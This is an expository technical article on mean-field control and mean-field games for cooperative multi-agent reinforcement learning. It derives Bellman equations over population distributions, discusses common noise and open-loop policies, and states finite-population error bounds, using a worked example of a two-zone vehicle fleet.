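# Mean-field games and mean-field control in cooperative multi-agent learning

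## Many cooperating agents and the average distribution

Mean-field methods are mathematical tools for controlling or predicting the behaviour of many similar decision-makers, such as a company's thousand taxis, ten thousand air conditioners that a utility switches on and off, or a swarm of small robots. The best action for one unit depends on what the others do, and the number of possible combinations of their actions is enormous. A mean-field method tracks only the proportion of units in each condition, rather than each individual unit, and computes how one typical unit should act given those proportions.

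The field has two main branches. In mean-field control, the aim is to find the rule that serves the whole population best. In mean-field games, it is to find a rule that no individual gains by abandoning while everyone else follows it. Mathematicians and engineers developed the theory of mean-field games in the mid-2000s. Since the late 2010s, researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error, have adapted both branches to teams of learning agents.

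### One agent

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, which has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a transition rule $p(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, where a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$.

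Two functions do most of the work. The value function is the expected discounted sum from a given state onwards:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

The Q-function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same sum when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a) \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

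An agent that knows $Q^*$ can act optimally without planning by picking the action with the highest entry in each state. Q-learning estimates this table from experience, without knowing $p$ or $r$ in advance. It must store a value for every state-action pair and try each pair many times, so it works only when the table is small.

### A team and its table

In cooperative multi-agent learning, $N$ agents act in one environment and either share a reward or try to maximise the average of their separate rewards. *A Survey on Large-Population Systems and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Tahir and colleagues, 2022) observes that if a central decision-maker sees everything, the team is formally a single agent whose state is the list of all the agents' states and whose action is the list of all their actions. In principle, the Bellman equation above then solves the problem.

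A small example makes the trouble visible. A company runs $N$ vehicles in two zones, A and B. At each step every vehicle either stays or moves, and a vehicle that moves is in the other zone at the next step. The company would like 70 per cent of its fleet in A. The reward per step is

$$1 - |\text{share in A} - 0.7| - 0.1 \times \text{share that moves}$$

where the share in A refers to the start of the step. This is the average of the vehicles' own rewards: each vehicle receives $1 - |\text{share in A} - 0.7|$ and pays 0.1 if it moves.

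Suppose there are 50 vehicles, 20 in A and 30 in B, so the share in A is 0.4, and let $\gamma = 0.9$. If no vehicle ever moves, the company earns 0.7 a step, for a discounted total of 7. If 15 vehicles move from B to A in the first step and none move again, the company earns 0.67 in that step and 1 in each later step, for a total of 9.67, and no plan does better. Moving all 30 overshoots, and the total is about 9.34 even if the company brings 15 back in the next step.

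Nobody needs a computer for this. But a program that knows nothing about the problem's structure, and treats the fleet as one big agent, needs the joint table, with one entry for every combination of all the agents' states and actions. Its size is

$$(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|)^N$$

Each vehicle has two states and two actions, so it has four state-action pairs, and the table for 50 vehicles has $4^{50}$ entries, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Filling it in once at a billion entries per second would take about forty trillion years.

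A central controller needs a lot of experience as well as a lot of memory. In *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, Gu, Guo and colleagues (2020) apply a standard Q-learning guarantee to such a controller. The guarantee depends on the covering time, roughly the number of steps the learner takes to try every table entry, which is at least $(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|)^N$ for a controller of $N$ agents. A neural network can replace the table to save memory, but Carmona and Laurière (2026) note in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* that exploring joint actions can still take a great deal of data as $N$ grows. This problem is known as the curse of many agents.

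The general cooperative problem is even harder when no central decision-maker sees everything. If each agent acts on its own partial observations, the problem is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time.

Other methods also avoid this exponential growth. Factored value functions build the team's Q-function from one small function per agent. VDN adds these functions together, and QMIX allows any increasing combination of them. Neither can represent every pattern of dependence between agents, and the problems on which QMIX improved the state of the art had at most eight agents. Sparse-network methods keep agents distinct and let each agent's decision depend only on its neighbours in a graph, but Gu and colleagues point out that on a dense graph the exponent in these methods' complexity can be as large as $N$.

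### Why counting is enough

Most entries in the vehicles' table are duplicates because the reward depends on how many vehicles are in A and how many move, not on which ones. Such agents are exchangeable. *Linear Quadratic Mean Field Teams* (2016) defines two agents as exchangeable if they have states, actions and random disturbances of the same kind, and if swapping them changes neither the system's dynamics nor its cost. Its example is air conditioners of the same type and tonnage, which are approximately exchangeable.

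For a whole team, write $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{a}$ for the lists of states and actions, and $\kappa$ for any reshuffling of the agents' labels. Exchangeability then means

$$r(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{a}) = r(\kappa(\mathbf{s}),\kappa(\mathbf{a})), \qquad p(\mathbf{s}'|\mathbf{s},\mathbf{a}) = p(\kappa(\mathbf{s}')|\kappa(\mathbf{s}),\kappa(\mathbf{a}))$$

It follows that $Q^*$ has the same symmetry. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to a table of zeros is known to converge to $Q^*$. The table of zeros is symmetric. If the current table is symmetric, so is the next one, because relabelling leaves the reward unchanged and only reorders the terms in the sum over next states and the maximum over next actions. Every table in the sequence is therefore symmetric, and so is the limit.

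If two joint state-action lists have the same number of agents in each state-action pair, one is a relabelling of the other. They therefore have the same Q-value, and the Q-function needs only one value for each set of counts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) prove a version of this in *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and also prove that some optimal policy ignores the labels. *Breaking the Curse of Many Agents* (2020) gives the corresponding result for a controller that takes one action on behalf of all agents, such as a central bank setting an interest rate. In that case, the Q-function depends on the agents only through the share in each state.

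For the 50 vehicles, the number of ways to spread them over the four pairs (in A and staying, in A and moving, in B and staying, in B and moving) is

$$\binom{50+3}{3} = 23{,}426$$

The best plan from earlier, with 20 vehicles staying in A, 15 staying in B and 15 leaving B, is one of those 23,426 rows. In the joint table it corresponds to about $7.3 \times 10^{21}$ entries, all with the value 9.67.

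The small table gives exactly the same answers as the large one, provided that the vehicles are exchangeable. If the fleet included ten slow trucks, the company would have to count trucks and cars separately.

Counting agents instead of tracking each one does not always make the table small enough, though. In the setting of Li and colleagues, the search space grows like $N^{|\mathcal{S}|}$ once there are more agents than states, which is polynomial in the number of agents but has the number of states as its exponent. A table for a thousand vehicles in two zones has about 168 million rows, which is large but feasible. A table for fifty agents with ten states and five actions each has about $5 \times 10^{28}$ rows, which is too large to use, as is the joint table for the two-zone fleet.

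### From counts to a distribution

Dividing the counts by $N$ gives the empirical distribution, which is the share of agents in each state or state-action pair. The rows of the small table are then points on a grid that gets finer as $N$ grows. The mean-field approach lets $N$ go to infinity and uses the limiting distribution, called the mean field, instead of the grid.

The approximation enters when the company tells each vehicle in B to toss a coin instead of naming the 15 that should leave. In the limit of an infinitely large fleet, exactly half of them leave and the share in A is 0.7. With 30 vehicles in B, the number that leave has a standard deviation of about 2.7, so the share in A typically differs from 0.7 by around five percentage points. In a fleet a hundred times larger, the typical difference is about half a point.

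Carmona and Laurière list weak coupling, as well as exchangeability, as a condition for the limit to be a good guide. Weak coupling means that no single agent has much influence on the others. If a company earned its reward only when exactly 35 of the 50 vehicles stood in A, the vehicles would be exchangeable, but one vehicle in the wrong place would eliminate the reward. A description in terms of smooth proportions would not capture that.

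### Where the idea came from

The averaging comes from physics. In 1907 Pierre Weiss explained magnets by treating each atom as if it sat in one average field, instead of being pulled separately by each of its neighbours. This reduced a problem about many atoms that was too hard to solve to a manageable problem about one atom, with the added condition that the field had to be consistent with the average behaviour of the atoms it acted on.

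About a century later, two groups extended the mean-field idea from atoms to agents that make decisions. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, worked in control engineering and were motivated partly by wireless networks and road traffic. They observed that any single agent has little effect on another, while the population as a whole has a large effect on each agent. Their method guesses the population's "mass effect", solves one agent's control problem against that guess, and requires that the guess be reproduced when all agents behave this way. Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, reached similar equations from economics and finance. They took the name from statistical mechanics and applied it to very large numbers of rational players with limited information.

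Economists have studied games with a continuum of players since the 1960s. According to Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022) in *Learning in Mean Field Games*, the main novelty of mean-field game theory is that it never has to represent that continuum, since one representative player and a distribution are enough. This avoids some awkward measure theory and gives a learning algorithm a small problem to work on.

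### Two questions

Let $r(x,a,\mu)$ be the reward an agent receives for taking action $a$ in state $x$ when the population has distribution $\mu$. Let $J(\pi;\mu)$ be that agent's expected discounted reward when it follows policy $\pi$ and the population distribution follows the path $\mu$ over time. Let $\mu^{\pi}$ be the path that results when every agent follows $\pi$.

Mean-field control asks for the team optimum, the policy with the highest average reward when everyone uses it:

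$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi;\mu^{\pi})$$

Mean-field games ask for a mean-field equilibrium, a policy $\hat\pi$ and a path $\hat\mu$ that fit each other:

$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi;\hat\mu) \quad \text{and} \quad \hat\mu = \mu^{\hat\pi}$$

The formulas look alike, but in the control problem a change of policy also changes the distribution, and the planner accounts for this effect. The distribution is therefore the state of the planner's decision problem, which has its own Bellman equation. In the game, the agent finds its best policy with the distribution held fixed, and the second condition then requires that distribution to be the one that results when all agents follow the policy. *Mean Field Markov Decision Processes* (2021) makes the same distinction for a finite population of statistically equal individuals, between the social optimum and a Nash equilibrium, in which no individual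 can gain by changing policy alone.

The second question also matters for cooperative teams, because many have no planner during learning. If each agent improves its own policy for its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment, learning can settle only at an equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its policy alone. That equilibrium may not be good for the team.

The standard measure of how far a policy is from equilibrium is its exploitability, the most that one agent could gain by deviating while everyone else keeps to the policy:

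$$\max_{\pi'} J(\pi';\mu^{\pi}) - J(\pi;\mu^{\pi})$$

Exploitability is zero exactly at a mean-field equilibrium. *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that in a large enough finite team, no agent that changes only its own policy can gain more than the exploitability plus an arbitrarily small margin.

In the two-zone example, suppose every vehicle in B tosses a coin in the first step to decide whether to move, and every vehicle stays where it is from then on. If 40 per cent of a very large fleet starts in A, each vehicle's expected reward is 9.67. A vehicle that never moves gets the same benefit from the fleet's new position but avoids the cost of moving, so its expected reward is 9.70. The exploitability is therefore 0.03, and the best rule for this fleet is not an equilibrium. An exploitability of zero also does not imply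 a high average reward, because exploitability measures what one agent could gain by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs, not what all the agents could gain by changing together.

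## Turning the many-agent problem into one decision problem

Mean-field control becomes an ordinary Markov decision process once the planner treats the population distribution as the state and a rule for the whole population as the action. This section formulates that problem, solves it for the two-zone fleet, and describes the drawbacks of the reformulation.

### One rule for the whole population

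A central controller of $N$ agents would normally issue $N$ instructions, but the mean-field planner issues a single decision rule $h$, which gives the probability $h(a|s)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Each agent observes its own state $s$ and samples its own action from $h(\cdot|s)$. For the fleet, the rule consists of the probability $h_A$ that a vehicle in zone A moves and the probability $h_B$ that a vehicle in zone B moves.

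The planner then needs to know where a rule takes the population. Let $p(s'|s,a,\mu)$ be the probability that an agent goes from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$ when the population has distribution $\mu$. A share $\mu(s)$ of the agents is in $s$, a fraction $h(a|s)$ of those takes action $a$, and a fraction $p(s'|s,a,\mu)$ of those ends up in $s'$. Adding up every route into $s'$ gives the new distribution:

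$$\mu'(s') = \Phi(\mu,h)(s') = \sum_{s} \mu(s) \sum_{a} h(a|s)\, p(s'|s,a,\mu)$$

The same bookkeeping gives the population's average reward, for which the letter $r$ with two arguments will stand:

$$r(\mu,h) = \sum_{s} \mu(s) \sum_{a} h(a|s)\, r(s,a,\mu)$$

Gu and colleagues set up the problem in this form, and they also let transitions and rewards depend on the distribution of actions, which $\mu$ and $h$ determine between them. In the fleet, one number $m$, the share in A, describes the whole distribution, and the two formulas become

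$$m' = m(1-h_A) + (1-m)h_B$$

$$r(m,h) = 1 - |m-0.7| - 0.1\,\big(m h_A + (1-m) h_B\big)$$

$\Phi$ is deterministic, even though every agent draws its actions, and often its next state, at random. These draws are independent given the current states and the rule, so the variance of the share of agents that ends up in $s'$ is at most $1/(4N)$. As $N$ goes to infinity, this variance falls to zero and the draws average out, as the vehicles' coin tosses did.

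The planner can therefore compute the whole future path of the distribution before the first step. Each vehicle can then carry out the plan without information about the rest of the fleet, using only its own zone, the time and a random number.

A finite team's problem can also be restated exactly in terms of distributions. In *Finite Approximations for Mean Field Type Multi-Agent Control and Their Near Optimality*, Bayraktar, Bäuerle and Kara (2023) take the empirical distribution as the state and the numbers of agents in each state-action pair as the action, and prove that the best achievable cost is the same as in the original team problem. This generalises the table of counts for the 50 vehicles. The solution can be hard to carry out because identical agents may have to act differently. If fifteen of the thirty vehicles in B are to leave, someone has to pick the fifteen. The infinite-population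 problem has a solution that every agent can follow identically, and Bayraktar and colleagues give this as a reason for using it, although doing so enlarges the set of possible distributions.

### The Bellman equation for distributions

The planner now wants the sequence of rules that maximises $\sum_t \gamma^t r(\mu_t,h_t)$, where $\mu_{t+1} = \Phi(\mu_t,h_t)$. Let $V(\mu)$ be the highest total from a starting distribution $\mu$, and let $Q(\mu,h)$ be the total if everyone uses $h$ in the first step and the planner chooses the best rules afterwards. The first step earns $r(\mu,h)$ and leaves the population at $\Phi(\mu,h)$. From there the planner faces the same problem again, one step later, so

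$$Q(\mu,h) = r(\mu,h) + \gamma V(\Phi(\mu,h))$$

The planner is free to choose the next rule, so $V(\mu')$ is the highest value of $Q(\mu',h')$ over all rules $h'$. Substituting this gives the Bellman equation:

$$Q(\mu,h) = r(\mu,h) + \gamma \sup_{h'} Q(\Phi(\mu,h),h')$$

Unlike the Bellman equation for one agent, this equation has no sum over next states, because only one next distribution is possible. A supremum replaces the maximum because there are infinitely many rules, and the planner might be able to approach the best value without reaching it.

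The derivation works because a policy's total reward depends on the agents' starting states only through $\mu$, and because $\mu$ and $h$ fix the next distribution whatever happened earlier. Gu and colleagues prove both facts, and also that the equation has exactly one bounded solution. If two candidate functions differ by at most $\delta$, substituting each into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most $\gamma\delta$, because the reward terms cancel and the rest carries a factor $\gamma$. Repeated substitution therefore shrinks any difference toward zero, so there cannot be two solutions, and it converges to the only solution when started from the zero function.

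If some rule attains the supremum for every distribution, then always using that rule is optimal. Gu and colleagues prove that such a rule exists when $\gamma(2L_P+1) < 1$, where $L_P$ is a Lipschitz constant that bounds how much the transition probabilities change per unit change in the distributions of states and actions. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this requires $L_P$ below about 0.056, so the crowd can have very little effect on how an agent moves. The fleet satisfies the condition only because its vehicles move independently of one another, which makes $L_P = 0$. Carmona and Laurière prove that an optimal stationary policy exists without any such bound if the dynamics and rewards are continuous and the sets of states and actions are compact. The condition is therefore part of Gu and colleagues' method of proof and is not necessary for existence.

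### The fleet from an even split

Suppose half of a very large fleet starts in each zone, so $m = 0.5$, and $\gamma$ is still 0.9. If no vehicle ever moves, the reward is 0.8 at every step and the discounted total is 8.0.

Now let each vehicle in B move with probability 0.4 in the first step, while the vehicles in A stay. Twenty per cent of the fleet moves, which lowers the first reward by 0.02 to 0.78. The share in A becomes 0.7, and every later reward is 1. The total is $0.78 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.78$.

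The Bellman equation can show that no other plan is better. Guess that

$$V(m) = 10 - 1.1\,|m-0.7|$$

and check the guess. Changing the share in A from $m$ to $m'$ costs at least $0.1|m'-m|$, so the best total from $m$ is the largest value over $m'$ of

$$1 - |m-0.7| - 0.1\,|m'-m| + 0.9\,\big(10 - 1.1\,|m'-0.7|\big)$$

Each unit of gap left after the move lowers the expression by 0.99, while closing that unit takes off only 0.1. The best choice is therefore $m' = 0.7$, which the fleet can reach from any starting share. The expression then equals the guess, $10 - 1.1|m-0.7|$. The Bellman equation has only one bounded solution, so the guess is correct. It gives 9.78 at $m = 0.5$. At $m = 0.4$ it gives 9.67, the same total as for the 50 vehicles that started with 20 in A.

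The Q-function from the even split shows how the total depends on the first rule. In this table, the vehicles in A stay and the planner acts optimally from the second step on.

| Probability that a vehicle in B moves | Share in A at the next step | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 9.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 9.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 9.78 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 9.67 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 9.45 |

The best rule has vehicles move with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so they need their coin flips. Without them, all the vehicles in a zone must do the same thing, and a fleet that starts evenly split can only ever have a share of 0, 0.5 or 1 in A. Before moving costs, those shares earn 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7 a step, so the fleet does best by staying put, for a total of 8.0.

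If an ordinary Markov decision process has an optimal policy, it has one that never randomises. Motte and Pham (2019), in *Mean-field Markov decision processes with common noise and open-loop controls*, point out that this does not carry over to mean-field control, where the best value with randomised rules can be strictly higher than the best value with rules that fix one action for each state and distribution.

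### Why one agent's own state is not enough

A simpler approach is to ignore the distribution and run ordinary Q-learning for one representative vehicle, with a four-entry table indexed by its own zone and action. Gu, Guo and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Dynamic Programming Principles for Mean-Field Controls with Learning*, on a similar problem with two states, 0 and 1. An agent can stay where it is or try to switch, and a switch succeeds with probability 0.5 from state 0 and 0.8 from state 1. The reward is the agent's state, minus the square of the population's average state, minus ten times the distance between the population's distribution and a target distribution.

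They ran 10,000 steps of Q-learning with $\gamma = 0.5$ from three starting populations, with 1, 50 and 99 per cent of the agents in state 0. The entry for staying in state 0 was −4.41, −4.56 and −4.87, respectively. The other entries also depended on the starting population, although a correct Q-function would not.

A finite run cannot prove that the values would still differ in the limit, but there is a reason to expect this that doesn't depend on simulation. When 40 per cent of the fleet is in A, half of the vehicles in B should leave; when 50 per cent is in A, 40 per cent of those in B should leave; and when 70 per cent is in A, none should. The small table has only one entry for "in B, move", so that entry has to average over all these situations. The weights in the average depend on which distributions the fleet passes through, and therefore on where the fleet began.

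Adding the distribution to the state would solve only half of the problem. A Q-function over single actions would still have one best action for each state and distribution, barring ties, so all the vehicles in B would leave together or stay together. The planner must choose a whole rule, so the Q-function needs both $\mu$ and $h$. The 2019 paper applies this larger Q-function to its example, and the inconsistency goes away.

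If the agents do not affect each other at all, the larger function adds nothing. The paper proves that in this case

$$Q(\mu,h) = \sum_{s} \mu(s) \sum_{a} h(a|s)\, Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the ordinary Q-function of one agent. The right-hand side is linear in $h$, and a linear function of a probability is highest at 0 or 1, so the agents need no coins. In the fleet's table above, $Q$ rises until the probability reaches 0.4 and then falls. That bend comes entirely from the interaction between the vehicles.

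### The price of the reduction

The number of agents has dropped out of the problem, but the new state and the new action are both continuous. A table can cover them only on a grid. The size of the grid depends on how many numbers it takes to describe a distribution and a rule. A distribution over $|\mathcal{S}|$ states takes $|\mathcal{S}|-1$ numbers, since the shares add up to 1. A rule takes $|\mathcal{A}|-1$ numbers for each state. Together that makes

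$$(|\mathcal{S}|-1) + |\mathcal{S}|(|\mathcal{A}|-1) = |\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - 1$$

Three numbers describe how the fleet is distributed. A grid with steps of 0.1 has 11 values for each number, or 1,331 points in all, whether the fleet has 50 vehicles or a million. The table of counts has 23,426 rows for 50 vehicles and grows with the fleet.

With ten states and five actions, however, describing a distribution and a rule takes 49 numbers. At ten grid values for each number, the mean-field table has about $10^{49}$ entries. The joint table has $50^N$ entries, so it is smaller for any team of up to 28 agents, and far smaller for a team of twenty.

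This count favours the joint table, because many of the $10^{49}$ grid points have shares that add up to more than 1 and so are not valid distributions. Only about $9 \times 10^{34}$ are valid, and the joint table exceeds that number at 21 agents instead of 29. Neither table is usable, and the grid is also coarse. With steps of 0.1, it cannot represent a state that holds 4 per cent of the population. Halving the step multiplies the size of the full grid by $2^{49}$, or about $6 \times 10^{14}$.

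A grid of step $\varepsilon$ has roughly

$$(1/\varepsilon)^{|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|-1}$$

points, so the number of state-action pairs has moved into the exponent, where the joint table has the number of agents. This is a very good trade for a thousand agents with two states each. For agents with many states it leaves a problem that still has to be approximated. Agents with continuous states, such as positions on a map, make it harder still, and Bayraktar and colleagues note that even after dividing such a state space into a finite number of cells, the set of distributions over the cells is continuous and needs a second round of approximation.

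Unlike entries in the joint table, nearby points on the grid have similar values if rewards and transitions change smoothly with the distribution, so a learning algorithm can interpolate between them instead of visiting each one.

### Shocks that hit everyone

The update $\Phi$ was deterministic because the noise was independent across agents. Common noise is randomness that all agents share, such as a storm, a power cut or a price change, and it does not average out however large the population is.

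Suppose a bridge joins the two zones, and at each step it closes with probability 0.2 after the vehicles have set out. When it closes, those vehicles return to their own zone and still incur the 0.1. Suppose instead that each vehicle breaks down on the way with probability 0.2, independently of the others, with the same consequences. The two situations are identical for any single vehicle, since each attempt fails with probability 0.2 in both.

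The planner can correct for the breakdowns. From the even split, it sends 25 per cent of the fleet instead of 20, a fifth of those fail, and the share in A becomes exactly 0.7. The total is 9.775, almost the same as before. It cannot correct for the bridge, because either everyone arrives or nobody does. The best it can do is send 20 per cent of the fleet and try again whenever the bridge was closed. The value $V$ of this plan satisfies

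$$V = 0.78 + 0.9\,(0.8 \times 10 + 0.2\,V)$$

which gives about 9.73.

With common noise the next distribution depends on the shared shock $z$ as well as on the rule, and the Bellman equation has to average over it:

$$Q(\mu,h) = r(\mu,h) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\sup_{h'} Q(\Phi(\mu,h,z),h')\Big]$$

The supremum is inside the expectation because the planner sees the shock's effect before choosing the next rule. The mean field is now random. Motte and Pham define it as the distribution of one agent's state and action given the common shocks so far, and prove that the population's empirical distribution converges to it as the population grows.

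Carmona and Laurière use a network of computers as their running example. Each computer is defended or undefended and infected or susceptible, which gives four states. The planner is penalized for both defence and infections, and chooses for each state the probability of requesting a change in protection. Individual infections average out over a large network, but a wave of attacks shifts the shares of computers in all four states at once. When such waves can occur, the planner cannot calculate the distribution's whole path in advance and has to keep observing either the distribution or the shocks that drive it.

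The planner can also create common randomness by drawing the rule at random before giving it to the population. Each computer's private draw averages out, but the draw of the rule does not, because all the computers share it. Carmona and Laurière recommend this during learning because it makes the population visit distributions it would otherwise never reach. An optimal policy does not need this shared randomness, though individual agents may still have to randomise.

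### Following the shocks or following the states

The policies described so far are closed-loop, meaning an agent's action probabilities depend on its current state and the current distribution. An open-loop policy instead uses the agent's initial information and the past shocks, both its own and common, and does not take later states as input.

In everyday engineering, "open-loop" often means a timetable that ignores whatever happens. Here the term is broader, and an open-loop policy can also keep track of the bridge closures. A timetable that sends 20 per cent of the fleet once and never reacts is worth 9.42. Suppose instead that the last digits of the vehicles' serial numbers are evenly spread in both zones, and every vehicle that started in B with a last digit from 0 to 3 sets out at each step until the bridge has been open once, then stays where it is. This open-loop policy achieves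 the full 9.73, and no vehicle needs to check its current zone or the share in A.

Motte and Pham chose open-loop policies because a planner often cannot see the states. Their examples include political opinions and health conditions, whose drivers, such as people's habits and navigation data, are increasingly recorded. They prove that the best open-loop policy achieves the same value as the best randomised closed-loop policy. The proof requires the agents' initial information to be rich enough to act as a source of random numbers, as the serial numbers did for the fleet. If the vehicles in B were indistinguishable and had no source of randomness, neither kind of policy could split them.

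Carmona and Laurière extend this result from the best policies to all policies. For any open-loop policy and starting distribution, they construct a closed-loop policy with the same value, and the reverse also holds. Under an open-loop policy, two different histories of shocks can lead to the same distribution but different actions, while a closed-loop policy depends only on the current distribution. They handle this by letting the planner randomize. Whenever the population reaches a distribution $\mu$, the planner draws one of the actions that the open-loop policy would have taken there, with the same frequencies. At every step, the distribution and the planner's action then have the same joint probabilities as under the open-loop policy. The expected reward at each step depends only on these probabilities, so the two policies have the same value.

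The two kinds of policy have equal value but are not equally easy to use. An open-loop policy has to record every relevant shock since the start, which Carmona and Laurière consider problematic in practice. A closed-loop policy doesn't need this record, but under common noise it needs an up-to-date measurement of the whole population.

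## Proofs that the error shrinks as the population grows

The planner's rule is optimal for an infinite fleet, but suppose the company has only 50 vehicles, 25 in each zone. Under this rule, each vehicle in B moves with probability 0.4 in the first step, and none move afterwards. On average, ten vehicles leave B and the share in A becomes 0.7. The number that leaves has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{25 \times 0.4 \times 0.6}$, or about 2.4 vehicles, so the share in A has a standard deviation of 0.049. For a fleet of 5,000 split the same way, it is 0.0049, because the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

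With 50 vehicles, the share in A ends up 0.039 away from 0.7 on average. The vehicles don't correct this error under this timetable, so the fleet loses an average of 0.039 in reward in every step from the second one on. Its expected discounted total reward is 9.43 instead of 9.78. With 5,000 vehicles, the total is 9.74.

If the dispatcher names exactly ten vehicles, no such error occurs, and the 50 vehicles earn the full 9.78. If the dispatcher lets the vehicles toss coins, counts them, and corrects the exact surplus or shortfall in the second step, the fleet loses only about 0.04. The loss therefore depends on both the size of the fleet and how it carries out the plan.

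### The theorem for a shared policy

Gu and colleagues prove the $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate for a whole class of problems. Let all $N$ agents follow the same policy $\pi$, whose inputs are an agent's own state and the team's current distribution. Write $J_N(\pi)$ for the team's expected average discounted reward and $J_\infty(\pi)$ for the reward of an infinite population that starts from the same distribution. The theorem is

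$$\sup_{\pi} \big| J_N(\pi) - J_\infty(\pi) \big| \le \frac{C}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The constant $C$ does not depend on $N$, and it grows with the numbers of states and actions only like $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|} + \sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|}$.

The theorem needs smoothness. Measure the distance between two distributions by adding up the absolute differences between their shares. Per unit of distance, rewards may change by at most $L_r$, transition probabilities by at most $L_P$, and the action probabilities of every admissible policy by at most $L_\Pi$. Rewards must also stay within fixed limits, and the constants must satisfy

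$$\gamma\,(2L_P+1)(1+L_\Pi) < 1$$

The proof compares two distributions, the team's $\mu^N_t$ and the infinite population's $\mu_t$, which start out equal. After each step, the distance between them has four sources.

| Source of the error | Largest expected size |
|---|---|
| Each agent draws its next state at random | $\sqrt{8\ln 2\,\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert/N}$ |
| Each agent draws its action at random, which affects where that agent goes | $\sqrt{8\ln 2\,\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert/N}$ |
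| The drawn actions shift the population's action distribution, and every agent's transition responds | $L_P\sqrt{8\ln 2\,\lvert\mathcal{A}\rvert/N}$ |
| The two distributions already differed before the step | $(2L_P+1)(1+L_\Pi)$ times the old distance |

The agents' random draws are independent, so their errors are of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, as before. The error also depends on the number of states because the distance equals the largest gap over all $2^{|\mathcal{S}|}$ ways of giving each state a plus or minus sign, and the expected maximum of that many small random averages grows like $\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|}$.

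The old distance passes through the policy and then through the dynamics. Agents in the finite team react to a slightly different distribution, so their action probabilities differ a little from those in the limit, and the transitions respond to both differences. Write $K = (2L_P+1)(1+L_\Pi)$ and let $e_t$ be the largest expected distance at step $t$ over all admissible policies. Adding up the four sources gives

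$$e_{t+1} \le K e_t + \frac{b}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad b = \sqrt{8 \ln 2}\,\big(2\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|} + L_P\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|}\big)$$

and, since $e_0 = 0$,

$$e_t \le \frac{b}{\sqrt{N}}\,\big(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{t-1}\big)$$

At any fixed step $t$ the error is of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, but the bound can grow like $K^t$. Discounting multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so the sum of the discounted bounds over all steps is finite only if $\gamma K < 1$, which is the theorem's condition.

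The bound covers every admissible policy at once, and that makes it useful for optimisation. Let $\pi^*$ be optimal in the limit and let $\pi$ be any competitor. Then

$$J_N(\pi^*) \;\ge\; J_\infty(\pi^*) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{N}} \;\ge\; J_\infty(\pi) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{N}} \;\ge\; J_N(\pi) - \frac{2C}{\sqrt{N}}$$

A team that uses the limit's best policy therefore does at most $2C/\sqrt{N}$ worse than the best policy in the class. The class contains only smooth policies that all agents share, so it excludes the dispatcher who names ten vehicles. The bound also requires the limit's optimal policy to belong to the class, which the theorem does not prove. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a guarantee with the same rate for games. If each of $n$ agents plays a mean-field equilibrium policy, no agent can gain more than order $1/\sqrt{n}$ by deviating.

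### How much the condition excludes

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice for tasks that last hundreds of steps, and policies that ignore the distribution, so that $L_\Pi = 0$, the condition becomes $2L_P + 1 < 1.0101$. This means $L_P$ must be below about 0.005. Moving the entire population from one state to another, with the mix of actions unchanged, can then change any single transition probability by at most about half a percentage point. The dynamics of traffic congestion and epidemics, two standard applications of mean-field models, depend on the population far more strongly than that.

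The two-zone fleet, for which $L_P = 0$, satisfies the theorem's condition when the vehicles follow a timetable, but not when they react to the share $m$ in A. Under the optimal closed-loop rule, a vehicle in B moves with probability $(0.7-m)/(1-m)$ when $m$ is below 0.7. This probability changes fastest near $m = 0.7$, which gives $L_\Pi = 10/3$, so the theorem requires $\gamma$ below about 0.23.

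Yet reacting removes the error. In the limit, this rule takes the fleet from any share to 0.7 in one step, so the old error should be multiplied by zero, but the proof multiplies it by $13/3$. Because $K$ can never be less than 1, the proof cannot show the old error shrinking, even when the system corrects it.

### Proofs that replace the condition

Bayraktar and colleagues use a similar condition, $2K_f\gamma < 1$, to bound the errors from approximating states and actions with finitely many values. Here $K_f$ is a Lipschitz constant that also includes the effect of an agent's own state and action. In their example of what goes wrong without the condition, every agent adds the population's average state to its own at each step, and its cost is its state. Agents that all start at 0 stay there at zero cost, but if they all start at 1, their states double at every step, and for $\gamma \ge 1/2$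 the total discounted cost is infinite.

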